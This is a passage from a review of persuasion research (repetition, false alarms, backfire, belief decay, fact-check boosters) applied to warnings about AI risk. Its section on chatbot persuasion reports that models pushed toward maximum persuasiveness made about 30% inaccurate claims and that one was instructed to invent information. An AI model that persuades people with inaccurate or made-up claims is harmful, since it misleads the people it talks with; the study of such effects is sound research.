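Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested how long the effect of a single exposure lasts. They analysed answers from 567 British adults, 507 of whom reached the last session. Participants sorted 64 trivia statements by topic and then rated 16 of them, mixed with 16 new ones, on a seven-point scale. They rated different sets of old and new statements a day, a week and a month later.

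In Henderson and colleagues' study, repeated statements scored 0.68 points higher than new ones immediately, 0.39 higher after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month, by which time about four-fifths of the effect had gone. Dechêne and colleagues had found no clear decline, but they mostly compared separate studies, which differed in their statements and tasks as well as their delays. Henderson and colleagues gave the same people the same task at every delay, which makes their result more convincing. They chose statements that hardly anyone would know, and caution that the pattern may not hold for topics on which people have strong beliefs.

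### When repetition turns against the speaker

When a speaker obviously wants something, the audience may start to wonder why they keep hearing the same sentence, whereas few people suspect a hidden motive behind a fact about giraffes.

Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system, which makes very small loans to poor people. The statement that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations appeared in the interview one, three, five or seven times. Koch and Zerback found that repetition made the statement more believable, as it does with trivia, but also made readers more likely to see the interview as an attempt to persuade them. Readers who saw it that way trusted the speaker less and rated the statement as less true. This is reactance, the resistance people feel when they think someone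 is trying to push them.

The evidence is weaker for the last step than for the first. Koch and Zerback controlled how often each reader saw the statement, but not who became suspicious. Readers who already disliked microcredit may have been quicker both to suspect the founder and to reject the claim.

Repetition can increase trust in the source of a message, as *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) found in four experiments. In *Wiederholung und Wahrheit*, Koch and Zerback repeated an election slogan and found that it became more credible only among people who already knew something about the topic. They also saw hints of an inverted U, in which the effect rises with repetition and then falls.

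Lu, Xie and Liu (2015), in *Inverted U-shaped model*, found a clearer inverted U with a warning. They asked 138 students at Peking University to read 60 short posts from a Chinese service similar to Twitter. Depending on the group, 3, 9, 15, 21 or 30 of the posts warned, in three slightly different wordings, that inspectors had found illegal additives in an energy drink. The rest were neutral. The students then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the drink was to harm them, how serious the harm would be and how worried they were, and Lu and colleagues averaged the three ratings.

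Perceived risk rose from 55 after 3 readings to 69 after 9, stayed about the same after 15 and 21 (68 and 67), then dropped to 52 after 30. The 3-reading and 30-reading groups differed significantly from the three groups in between, but not from each other.

This is the closest of these experiments to a public warning about a new technology, but each group had only about 28 students, and the whole fall depends on the group that read the warning 30 times. That group also saw the fewest other posts, so about half the posts they read were about the same drink. They might reasonably have suspected a smear by a rival company or guessed what the experiment was about. Lu and colleagues suggest that the students grew used to the threat or resented the repetition, but they didn't measure either. Every group saw the warning, so the experiment can't show whether reading it 30 times left people less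 worried than not reading it at all.

When a message contains arguments, people can think more about them on a second hearing. In 1979, Cacioppo and Petty played people a persuasive message one, three or five times and found that agreement rose and then fell as repetition increased. According to *Repeated Messages*, a summary of this work, the number of arguments people remembered was barely related to how much their attitudes changed. Their own thoughts about the message predicted the change better. People had fewer objections after moderate repetition, but more as it continued. Cacioppo and Petty concluded that a few repetitions let people appreciate a good argument, but that further repetition bored or annoyed them, which led them to find fault with it.

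Later researchers found that repetition could also make people think less carefully. Claypool, Mackie and colleagues (2004), in *The effects of personal relevance and repetition on persuasive processing*, tried to explain the conflict by varying how much the topic mattered to the listener. Repetition made people more sensitive to the difference between strong and weak arguments when the topic mattered to them, and less sensitive when it didn't. If this holds for AI risk, repeating a weak argument would be a particularly bad way to persuade people who already care about it.

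### Is there a right number of exposures?

Schmidt and Eisend pooled experiments on advertising and found, as Hassan and Barber report, that attitudes improved up to about 10 exposures and then worsened. In a meta-analysis, Montoya and colleagues found that people's liking for something new and neutral peaked at about 62 exposures.

| Material and number of exposures | What researchers measured | What happened |
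|---|---|---|
| Trivia, up to 27 (Hassan and Barber) | Truth ratings a week later | Rose, with no clear gain after 9 |
| A claim in an interview, up to 7 (Koch and Zerback) | Belief in the claim | Familiarity raised it, suspicion lowered it |
| Posts about a food hazard, 3 to 30 (Lu and colleagues) | Perceived risk | Highest from 9 to 21, lower at 3 and 30 |
| A persuasive message, up to 5 (Cacioppo and Petty) | Agreement | Rose, then fell |
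| Advertisements, many studies (Schmidt and Eisend) | Attitudes | Rose until about 10, then fell |
| New and neutral things, many studies (Montoya and colleagues) | Liking | Rose until about 62, then fell |

No single number of repetitions fits all of these results. Ten is the peak for advertisements and falls within the range where worry about the energy drink was high, but Cacioppo and Petty's listeners had turned against the message by the fifth hearing. The agreement at ten is probably a coincidence, since liking an advertisement, worrying about a drink and believing a claim are different outcomes.

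There also isn't much evidence on repeated messages. Koch (2017), in *A repetition-frequency-model of persuasive communication*, complains that most media-effects researchers show people a message only once and assume that repeated exposure works similarly.

In several of these experiments, though, the first few exposures produce most of the increase in belief. Suppose Dilys has read the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction 19 times, and her newest employee has never seen it. On the logarithmic measure, one reading would raise the employee's belief as much as 20 more would raise Dilys's, and the actual ratings level off even faster. A campaign that reaches only people like Dilys therefore puts most of its effort where it has the least effect. It would probably do better to find people who haven't heard the warning, or to give Dilys a new argument or a new source.

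Belief seems more likely to fall when the audience can see that someone is trying to persuade them, or when the repetition becomes tedious. Hassan and Barber found no fall even after people had seen a trivia statement 27 times, perhaps because nobody was trying to persuade them. Warnings about AI usually come from people who want a new law, a donation or a halt to someone else's work, so they are more like the microcredit interview than the trivia statements.

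People can also grow tired of a whole subject. Researchers call this message fatigue, and it builds up over months or years of hearing about the same topic, often from many different speakers. Researchers can bore people with one message in an hour-long experiment, but they learn little from it about a public that has heard about AI regularly in the news since 2023. A good new argument might fail with tired listeners because they stop listening as soon as they hear that the topic is AI.

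### Warnings without harm

People can also respond less to a warning after earlier warnings turned out to be false alarms. This is called the false-alarm effect, or cry-wolf effect. Unlike boredom, it can be a reasonable reaction, because each false alarm is evidence about the source of the warnings.

Suppose Gethin moves to Oklahoma. He thinks there is a 5% chance of a tornado on any stormy evening, and that the siren sounds before 90% of tornadoes and on 10% of stormy evenings without one. When he hears it, the likelihood ratio is 90/10, or 9, and his estimate rises from 5% to 32%. After a spring full of sirens and no tornadoes, he decides that the siren must sound on 30% of stormy evenings without a tornado. The ratio is now only 3, so the next siren raises his estimate from 5% to 14%. He would still be wise to go to the cellar, since going takes ten minutes and staying upstairs could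 kill him, but he might start to treat 14% as if it were zero.

Field studies have reached different conclusions about whether people respond like this to real tornado warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes in places with different records of false alarms. They estimated that a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. They controlled for other differences between the places, but false alarms were not assigned at random, so some of the gap could have another cause.

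Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, where most tornado warnings are false alarms. A county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict whether its residents said they would protect themselves. Most residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their impressions of the false-alarm rate had no relation to the true rate, so the true rate could hardly have made them complacent. But people may not act during a tornado as they say they would in a survey. Simmons and Sutter counted actual deaths and injuries, so their result is still a reason to take the cry-wolf effect seriously.

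Critics say that people who warn about AI have cried wolf too. One of their examples is GPT-2, a text-generating system that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company held back the full version because it feared misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of it. More capable systems have been released every year since, and none has caused human extinction.

People who defend the warnings can reply that OpenAI was taking a precaution against something that might happen, not predicting that it would, just as people who wear seat belts aren't predicting a crash. They can also point out that most warnings about extinction concern systems more capable than any that exist, so the years without a catastrophe are roughly what the people giving the warnings expected.

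How much those quiet years should count depends on what the warning predicted. Suppose one campaigner told Gethin that, if the danger was real, there was an 80% chance of catastrophe by last Christmas, and none came. That outcome had a 20% chance if the campaigner was right and a 100% chance if there was no danger, so the ratio is 0.2 and Gethin's belief in the danger should drop from 5% to about 1%. If another campaigner had put the chance of catastrophe at only 2%, the ratio would be 0.98 and Gethin's belief should barely change.

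The critics still have a point about warnings with no date. Quiet years can't count against such a warning, but listeners also have no way to check it. Warnings of extinction are even harder to judge, because people can only judge them if extinction hasn't happened. A campaigner can still build a record by predicting smaller harms with dates, such as a particular kind of AI break-in within two years, and accepting the loss of credibility if the predictions fail.

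Listeners may not judge each speaker on that speaker's own record. Suppose about a dozen people have warned Dilys about AI, some saying it would ruin elections, some that it would take her nephew's job, and some that it would kill everyone. If her nephew is still employed, she may trust all of them less, including those who never mentioned jobs. In Aesop's fable, by contrast, the villagers have only one boy to judge, and the wolf still comes after they stop listening to him.

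## How much contrary evidence does it take to overturn a settled belief?

The people who read about giraffes and energy drinks had no opinion to defend, but many people who hear a warning about AI already have an opinion about it, and some have argued for it in front of their friends. Contrary evidence might weaken such a belief gradually, have no effect until there is a lot of it, or even strengthen the belief. Psychologists once took the last possibility seriously, but it now looks uncommon.

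### Bad news about a favourite

Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson (2010), in *The Affective Tipping Point*, tested how much bad news it takes to turn voters against a candidate they like. They recruited 207 people in eastern Iowa for a simulated primary election between four fictional candidates from each voter's own party, and analysed data from 189 of them. For 25 minutes, headlines about the candidates came and went on a screen, and participants clicked on the ones they wanted to read. After about seven minutes, participants rated each candidate from 0 to 100.

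From then on, the computer altered some of the information about each person's favourite candidate to make it negative. Usually it gave the candidate a position the voter disagreed with. For example, a supporter of abortion rights might learn that the candidate opposed abortion. Redlawsk and colleagues randomly set the chance that an item would be altered at 0%, 10%, 20%, 40% or 80%.

By the end of the campaign, people in the 0% and 10% groups liked their favourite slightly more than before, and people in the 20% group had hardly changed their minds. Ratings fell clearly only in the 40% and 80% groups.

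These percentages were approximate, because people chose what to read and sometimes disagreed with positions that the computer had left alone. Redlawsk and colleagues therefore used the random assignment to estimate the effect of the bad news people actually saw, and fitted a curve:

change in rating = 1.207x − 0.055x² + 0.0005x³ + other terms

Here x is the percentage of bad news, and the other terms control for the first rating and the number of items read. The slope of the curve is 1.207 − 0.11x + 0.0015x², which falls to zero when x is about 13.4. Up to that point, more bad news went with a higher rating. Beyond it, the rating fell but stayed above its level with no bad news until x reached about 28. Redlawsk and colleagues call the peak the affective tipping point because they think emotions explain it.

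The researchers attribute the rise to motivated reasoning, which aims to protect a conclusion the person already likes. People spent longer on bad news than on good news (9.2 seconds against 8.6 for a 30-word item). Those who saw a little bad news later remembered more good things about their favourite candidate than those who saw none, perhaps because they had responded to each disappointment by recalling why they liked the candidate.

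Redlawsk and colleagues attribute the fall to anxiety, which they think makes people stop defending their choice and pay attention. As the share of bad news grew, people found the vote harder, felt less confident about it and reported more feelings such as distress and nervousness than before the campaign. These signs of unease then declined in the group with the most bad news. Fewer than 20% of that group voted for their original favourite, so most had already switched to another candidate.

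The evidence about anxiety is only a correlation. People reported their feelings after voting, so they may have felt uneasy because they were changing their minds, rather than the other way round. Redlawsk and colleagues tried to make half the participants anxious by telling them that the project's funding depended on how well they did, but this had too little effect to be useful.

The early strengthening is also doubtful. The changes in the 0%, 10% and 20% groups did not differ significantly from one another, and Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, note that the effects of small doses were indistinguishable from zero. With about 37 people in each group, the experiment is better evidence that a lot of bad news lowers support than that a little raises it.

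Even if the tipping point is real, a campaigner could not use the 13% figure to decide how many warnings to give. It is a share of what people read, so it would mean 3 items for someone who reads 20 and 26 for someone who reads 200. The voters had also favoured their candidate for only seven minutes when the bad news began. Redlawsk and colleagues expect committed partisans in a real election to need much more bad news.

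Judging a candidate also differs from judging a technical risk. Each position a voter dislikes is itself a reason to like the candidate less, so ten such positions are ten reasons. Ten reports of AI systems misbehaving are reasons to expect a catastrophe only if they make one more probable, and they may all illustrate the same fault. The disappointed voters could also switch to one of three other candidates, but someone who stops believing that AI is safe has no alternative as pleasant.

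### Eight minutes with a chatbot

The voters received bad news one item at a time. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested the effect of concentrated contrary evidence on beliefs people already held. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and give their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarized each theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.

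Each person then had a three-round written conversation with the model, which took 8.4 minutes on average. With a randomly chosen 60% of people, the model argued against the theory and answered the evidence each person had given. With the rest, it discussed something unrelated, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

In the first experiment, which had 774 believers, the argument lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated chat did. Belief fell by 21% of its starting level after the argument and by 1% after the unrelated chat. In a larger second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. Costello and colleagues questioned the people who had heard the argument again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change since the end of the conversation. About 14% of people didn't answer the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original level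 of belief, a difference of 12.7 points would remain.

This is a large effect for eight minutes, but most people did not abandon their theory. About 27% of those who heard the counterarguments ended below 50 on the scale. The effect was smaller for people who said the theory was extremely important to how they saw the world. The conversation lowered their belief by about 6 points more than the unrelated chat did.

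A fluent enough chatbot might talk people out of true beliefs as easily as false ones. Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker, who rated 127 of 128 claims the chatbot made in a sample of the conversations as true and the other as misleading. A few participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. The conversation didn't reduce these participants' belief, but they made up only 1.2% of cases, too few to be sure.

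The participants were also paid to take online surveys and had agreed to answer whatever they were asked. Someone who runs a conspiracy group might not finish the conversation, let alone be persuaded by it.

### Which ingredient did the work?

The chatbot was polite, patient, apparently neutral and full of facts, and any of these could explain its success. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed such features one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans.

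| What people received | Average fall in belief, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| The full conversation | 10.9 |
| The model aimed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The model kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| People knew the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| The model had to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
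| **Second experiment** | |
| The full conversation | 14.6 |
| One message answering the person's own reasons | 11.8 |
| A conversation about something unrelated | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The model's messages then relied on stories, analogies and emotional appeals, such as a request that people who thought the 9/11 attacks were an inside job consider the victims. The messages were just as friendly as before, but belief fell only about a third as much.

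Telling people that the chatbot was meant to change their minds made no clear difference. Readers of the microcredit interview were less forgiving of the founder's motives. The chatbot's aim may have mattered less because it kept offering new reasons, whereas the founder repeated one claim. But the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect, so disclosing the chatbot's aim may still have made it somewhat less persuasive.

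Costello and colleagues also asked people in the second experiment about the counterarguments they had already heard against their theory. Those who had heard many changed their views about as much as those who had heard few, but those who thought the counterarguments they knew were weak changed their views less. A person can evidently hear objections for years without hearing one that addresses their own reasons for believing, so past exposure to counterarguments doesn't show that no argument will persuade them.

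None of these versions removed the tailoring, although Costello and colleagues think it matters. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested something similar in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, using conversations about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They gave some of the models personal information, such as the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it. This added less than half a point to the effect on average. People may base their opinions on public policy less on specific evidence than they do their conspiracy theories, which would leave a tailored answer with less to refute.

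### One exposure or twenty-six arguments?

A conversation with the chatbot counts as one exposure, but the full version in the first 2026 experiment contained about 26 separate factual claims. Making the same case in newspaper headlines might take a month.

Each claim in that experiment may have contributed little. Average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6. If one person's belief changed by that much, their odds would fall from about 4.1 to 2.3, which by Bayes' rule implies a combined likelihood ratio of 0.55. Twenty-six independent claims of equal strength could produce this with a ratio of 0.98 each, too close to 1 for anyone to notice the effect of a single claim.

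Another possibility is that one claim caused the whole change in belief and the other 25 had no effect, which would produce the same average result. For example, a man who thinks the moon landings were faked because the American flag seemed to wave might learn that a horizontal rod held it out. If the flag was his main reason, that fact alone could account for the whole change.

Hackenburg and colleagues provide some evidence for gradual accumulation. When they compared different instructions for the models, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The average conversation in their experiments contained 5.6 claims and moved opinion by 9.4 points. They estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions would produce 22.1 claims and move opinion by 15.9 points. At 0.3 points each, the extra claims would account for about 5 of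 the extra 6.5 points.

This can be consistent with the conspiracy experiment, where the short replies contained a third fewer claims and worked at least as well. At 0.3 points per claim, dropping eight or nine claims would reduce the effect by less than 3 points, which that experiment was too small to detect.

The figure of 0.3 is uncertain because Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned instructions rather than numbers of claims, and an instruction to use evidence may change other things about a conversation. A better test would give everyone the same strong claim and then randomly vary how many more claims each person got. Another would give some people 26 claims in one sitting and others one claim a day.

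The models were also less accurate when they made more claims. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The errors themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, since telling one model to make up information produced more false claims without making it more persuasive. Few people could have checked 22 claims in the roughly nine minutes they had, so they may have been responding partly to how much evidence there seemed to be.

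Conversations with a model also moved opinion 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message written by the same model. In the conspiracy experiment, a single message produced an estimated 79% of the full effect (plausible range 58% to 101%), so several rounds of conversation are useful but probably not essential.

The political effects faded more than the effects on conspiracy beliefs. After a month, 36% to 42% of the immediate political effect remained. The two sets of experiments differed in country, topic and kind of belief, so it is hard to say why the political effects faded more.

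Few people can supply evidence as quickly as these models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a comparison between AI and human persuaders, who included lay people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, four of them world champions. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might do as well as a chatbot against conspiracy theories if they had comparable evidence to hand. A volunteer who wants to persuade a neighbour about AI might therefore gain more from learning the answers to common objections than from practising a warm manner.

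However, a volunteer arguing that AI could cause human extinction may have fewer answers to learn. The chatbot could draw on decades of published investigations into the moon landings and the Kennedy assassination, while the volunteer has to rely much more on forecasts. No experiment on conspiracy theories can show that forecasts persuade people as well as established facts do.

### Does evidence backfire?

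In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that corrections could make a false belief stronger. They gave people mock news articles, some of which included a correction. Conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it did. This became known as the backfire effect.

Later researchers mostly did not find a backfire effect. Guess and Coppock report that Wood and Porter failed to replicate the experiment, then ran 36 versions of it on different issues and found a backfire in only one. Vaccines are a more persistent exception. Two studies by Nyhan and colleagues found that correcting a misperception about vaccines could make wary people less inclined to vaccinate. However, the intention to vaccinate can fall even if the false belief doesn't get stronger.

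The idea that evidence drives people apart goes back at least to 1979, when Lord, Ross and Lepper gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty the same mixed evidence about whether it deters crime. Each side reported becoming more convinced of its view. Because everyone saw evidence for both sides, the experiment couldn't show what evidence for only one side would have done.

Guess and Coppock updated the materials and gave two research reports each to 683 people with firm views. They randomly varied whether the reports found that the death penalty reduced crime, increased it or made no clear difference. People given two reports that it reduced crime believed in deterrence more than people given two reports that it increased crime, by about one point on a seven-point scale among both supporters and opponents. Support for the death penalty differed less, by about 0.7 points among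 supporters and 0.2 among opponents. The two results are consistent, since someone can accept that executions deter murder and still think they are wrong.

They ran two other experiments. In one, 1,170 people watched videos about the minimum wage. Supporters of a higher minimum wage who saw two videos against raising it proposed a wage about $1.70 an hour lower than supporters who saw one video on each side. In the other, 2,122 people saw evidence about gun control shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, and most measures of their opinions barely changed. Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 of them were statistically significant.

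An average can hide a minority who move away from the evidence. If 90 people move 5 points towards the evidence and 10 move 5 points away, the average still moves 4 points towards it. Guess and Coppock acknowledge this, and conclude only that backfire is rare. They also looked for backfire among groups that might be especially prone to it, such as people with extreme views, and didn't find it.

Backfire isn't always irrational either. Suppose Gethin thinks an AI company publicises frightening tests mainly when its products are disappointing. A frightening test would then have a likelihood ratio below 1 for him, so hearing about it would make him slightly less worried.

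### When the argument turns nasty

Kim (2025), in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, offers one explanation for the conflicting results. Some earlier experiments gave people contrary evidence and also made them angry, so nobody could tell which caused the resistance.

Kim separated the two in an experiment with 4,506 Americans. Kim first asked half of them to write about what dissatisfied them in their own party, and the other half to write about why they preferred it and disliked the other one. Some then read an article with evidence that the Affordable Care Act (Obamacare) was slowing the growth of health costs, some read that it was speeding up that growth, and others read about Greek debt. Half of the health articles also contained insults. One called Republicans in Washington "idiotic".

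In the calmest version, people had criticised their own party and the article was civil. Unwelcome evidence then moved their attitude to the law by 6 points on average, and welcome evidence by 4. When the writing task, the insults or both made the setting hostile, unwelcome evidence moved people by only 3 points and welcome evidence by 7. Democrats and Republicans ended up about 5 points further apart than if they had read nothing about the law, whereas the gap narrowed slightly in the calm version.

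The hostile setting weakened the average effect of unwelcome evidence but didn't reverse it. Because the writing and reading tasks were assigned at random, differences in knowledge or values can't easily explain the result. In an earlier experiment by Kim, strong evidence shifted people's views more than weak evidence did, and neither kind made the parties' views diverge.

Obamacare had been a partisan issue for years, so the effect may be smaller on a topic that people don't yet associate with a party. Still, someone who publishes a list of AI break-ins and calls everyone who isn't alarmed a fool will probably delight readers who were already alarmed, while the list alone might have done more to persuade the doubters.

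### A midnight sun in Antarctica

In most of these experiments, people saw the evidence on a screen and could suspect that someone had made it up. In December 2024, Will Duffy, a Colorado pastor, took a few flat-earth believers and some people who accept that the earth is round to Antarctica so they could look at the sky for themselves.

They went to see whether the sun would stay up all night, as it must that far south in December if the Earth is a tilted globe. The usual flat-earth map has the North Pole in the middle, Antarctica as a wall of ice around the edge and the sun circling overhead, so nobody standing at one point on the edge could see the sun for 24 hours straight. Prominent flat-earthers had long denied that Antarctica had a midnight sun.

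The sun stayed up, and Jeran Campanella, who had made flat-earth videos for years, admitted on camera that he had been wrong about the sun, but did not declare that the earth was a globe. Another flat-earth video maker on the trip treated the sun as a single data point that settled nothing about the earth's shape. Believers who stayed home suggested that the footage was fake or that the travellers were part of the deception.

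For the people on the ice, the observation was about as decisive as evidence can be that there is a midnight sun, because they had said in advance what they expected and could hardly suspect themselves of staging it. It was less decisive about whether the earth is flat, because a determined believer can draw a new map on which the sun moves differently. The people at home had only a report, which they could explain away as they had photographs from space.

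The trip also included only a few flat-earthers, all of whom had agreed to go. People who accept such an invitation are probably more willing to change their minds than those who refuse, so the trip can't show how flat-earthers in general would react to the same evidence.

The most useful part for arguments about AI may have come before the trip, when both sides committed to different predictions about something they could all check. People who disagree about AI could do the same by writing down what they expect from a particular safety test, who they would trust to run it and how much each result would change their minds. Otherwise, after an AI break-in, Dilys can always decide that careless security staff were to blame.

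### The flood that never came

*When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the most famous account of people who kept a belief after it was disproved. Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, told her followers that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue them. Festinger and his colleagues sent observers to join the group undercover.

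According to the book, when neither the flood nor the saucers arrived, Martin announced that the group's faith had saved the world. Members who had avoided publicity then began contacting newspapers and looking for converts. The book explains this through cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with what one has done. A man who had lost his job over the flood prediction could ease that discomfort by persuading others that he had been right. The effect depended on being with other believers, since followers who had waited at home alone mostly lost their faith.

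In 2025, Thomas Kelly challenged this story in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, an article based on newly unsealed archival papers. Kelly argues that the group had been seeking converts well before the prophecy failed, and that its members quickly gave up their beliefs afterwards. He also accuses the researchers of interfering, saying that Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and that the team fabricated psychic messages.

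If Kelly is right, the book is very poor evidence that a failed prediction makes people believe more strongly. Even if every detail were accurate, it would be weak evidence, because it describes one small group that included several undercover researchers. Their presence alone may have encouraged the other members, who would have seen apparently sensible newcomers taking the prophecy seriously.

Martin's later life doesn't fit neatly with either account. No flood came, and her group in Chicago broke up. But she later led another religious group under the name Sister Thedra, and for decades she published messages that she said came from beings in space. One failed prediction had not convinced her that its source was unreliable.

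## How long does a change of mind last, and do repeated messages add up?

Most researchers measure belief within minutes of trying to change it, and they rarely follow anyone for more than a few months. Those who check again later have found varying amounts of decay, the shrinking of an effect over time. Conspiracy believers who had argued with a chatbot showed no significant return to their earlier beliefs after two months, while more than half the effect of chatbots' political arguments had disappeared after one month.

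If a change of mind fades, repeating the message might raise belief above its first peak, restore it to that peak, or protect what remains against counterarguments. Suppose a radio interview raises Dilys's estimate of the chance of extinction from 2% to 10%, and it has slipped to about 5% when she hears another interview a month later. If the gains add up, her estimate rises by another 8 points to 13%. If the second interview only restores what she lost, her estimate returns to 10%. If it only protects her belief, her estimate stays at 5%, but a podcast about AI hype no longer lowers it to 2%. A campaigner could call any of these a success, but if repetition only restores belief, the campaign has to continue indefinitely to maintain it.

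Even when gains add up, decay limits them. Suppose Dilys hears an interview every month, each one adds 8 points, and she keeps 40% of her total gain until the next. Her gain is 8 points after one interview, 11.2 after two (3.2 left over plus 8) and 12.5 after three. It can never exceed this limit:

highest gain = gain from each exposure ÷ (1 − share kept until the next exposure)

In this example the limit is 8/0.6, or 13.3 points. Three months after the last interview, less than 1 point would be left. With weekly interviews, she would keep about 80% of the effect from one interview to the next, and the limit would rise to 40 points, but only if every interview were as persuasive as the first. Experiments on repetition within a single sitting suggest that later interviews would be less persuasive.

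### Four waves of climate news

Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022), in *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage*, ran a panel experiment on news about climate change. They questioned the same Americans in four waves in the autumn of 2020, and 2,898 took part in the last. A university press release reposted by Global Plant Council, *Science coverage of climate change can change minds briefly*, describes what participants read. In the first wave, they read real articles from the popular media that reflected the scientific consensus. In each of the next two waves, they read another science article, an opinion piece sceptical of climate science, an article about the partisan debate, or something unrelated. In the fourth wave, they only answered questions.

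After each wave, the researchers asked participants whether they thought climate change was happening and had a human cause, and whether they favoured government action and renewable energy. The researchers randomly assigned what each person read, varying both the number of science articles and the material that competed with them.

At first, the science articles made people's beliefs more accurate and increased their support for government action, including among Republicans and people who had rejected human-caused climate change. Immediate gains like these can be small. In a separate experiment, *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, 935 climate sceptics each read one newspaper article. Compared with unrelated articles, articles about climate change raised belief in the urgency of the problem by 0.23 of a standard deviation, but raised an index that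 also covered policy support, personal action and donations by only 0.07.

In Nyhan and colleagues' panel, the gains had largely disappeared by the later waves. Sceptical opinion pieces also reversed them. *New Study Finds Belief in Climate Change Drops Amid Skeptical Content* (George Washington University, 2022) reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to doubt the consensus after reading such a piece. Articles about the partisan fight over climate policy had no measurable effect, so people seem to have responded to arguments against the science rather than to news of political disagreement.

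A change of mind can therefore fade because people forget the message, or be reversed because they hear opposing arguments. A reminder might help someone who has forgotten an article, but someone who has read a rebuttal may need an answer to it.

In MPR News' *Factual climate change reporting can influence Americans positively, but not for long*, Thomas Wood, one of the researchers, concludes from the experiment that people need to hear the same accurate messages "again and again", and adds that the news media isn't designed to work that way. The decay is good evidence that one article is not enough, but Wood's advice also needs evidence that repetition helps. The paper's abstract reports the immediate gains, their decay and the damage from sceptical articles, but no larger or longer-lasting gain from a second science article. An abstract covers only the main results, so this is a weak reason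 to think that the second article added nothing.

Suppose a warning about AI risk changes people's minds, but the effect is gone a week later. Weekly warnings might sustain it, but researchers would have to test this, because the effect may fade even when the warning is repeated.

### The same fact-checks twice

An experiment on COVID-19 tests more cleanly whether exposures add up. *Fact Checks on COVID-19 Misperceptions Need Boosters* (Olson, 2022) describes it as the first study to estimate the effects of COVID-19 fact-checks over time and across countries. Nyhan, Jason Reifler and five colleagues asked people in the United States and Great Britain to rate four false claims from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). The claims were that China had created the virus as a weapon, that a group funded by Bill Gates had patented it, that antibiotics worked against it, and that hydroxychloroquine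 was a proven cure.

On two later occasions, the researchers randomly gave each person either four articles debunking the claims or four unrelated articles. They drew lots afresh each time, which produced four groups:

| Group | First occasion | Second occasion |
|---|---|---|
| No fact-checks | Unrelated articles | Unrelated articles |
| Early only | Fact-checks | Unrelated articles |
| Late only | Unrelated articles | Fact-checks |
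| Both | Fact-checks | Fact-checks |

On the second occasion, comparing the "early only" group with the group that saw no fact-checks shows how much of the early effect remained. Comparing the "both" group with the "late only" group shows whether seeing fact-checks on both occasions has a larger effect than seeing them only on the second.

The fact-checks immediately lowered belief in the false claims, by about 0.23 points in the United States and 0.25 in Britain. Roughly a month later in the United States and two months later in Britain, the researchers could detect no remaining effect. Given the margins of error, any remaining effect was at most about a quarter of the immediate effect in the United States and about a third in Britain. Repeating the fact-checks lowered belief again, but people who had already seen them gained no clear extra benefit.

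In trivia experiments, people who had seen a statement nine times still believed it more a week later than people who had seen it once. But the repeats in those experiments came within an hour, while the fact-check readers waited a month or more. By then, the fact-check readers may have forgotten so much that the repeat was almost like a first exposure. If so, the gap between exposures matters as much as how many there are.

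The study tested at most two exposures, from an unnamed source and with identical articles each time. The researchers acknowledge that several sources might have had more effect. They also suspect that the volume of other news about COVID-19 overwhelmed any effect their articles had. American polarisation can't be the whole explanation, because the effects faded in Britain as well as the United States, and Britain had less partisan conflict over the pandemic.

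Olson's public summary concludes that "frequent exposure is necessary". This resembles Wood's advice and has a little more support, because a second exposure worked in this experiment. Nobody tested the effect of a tenth, or whether people who kept receiving the same article would start to resent it.

### Boosters against opposing messages

Some researchers try to protect a belief before anyone attacks it, a method they call inoculation. They warn people that someone may try to mislead them, then show them a weakened version of the misleading argument and explain its flaw. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* tested the idea on 2,167 people. Telling people about the scientific consensus on human-caused climate change raised their estimate of expert agreement by about 20 percentage points. When people also saw misinformation claiming that there was no consensus,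 the gain disappeared. Warning them about the misinformation beforehand preserved part of the gain.

That study didn't measure how long the protection lasted. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) measured this in five experiments with 11,759 participants. In one of them, people estimated the percentage of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing global warming, then read a misleading petition against the consensus. The petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80%, but among people who read an inoculation message just before the petition, the estimate rose from 85% to 92%.

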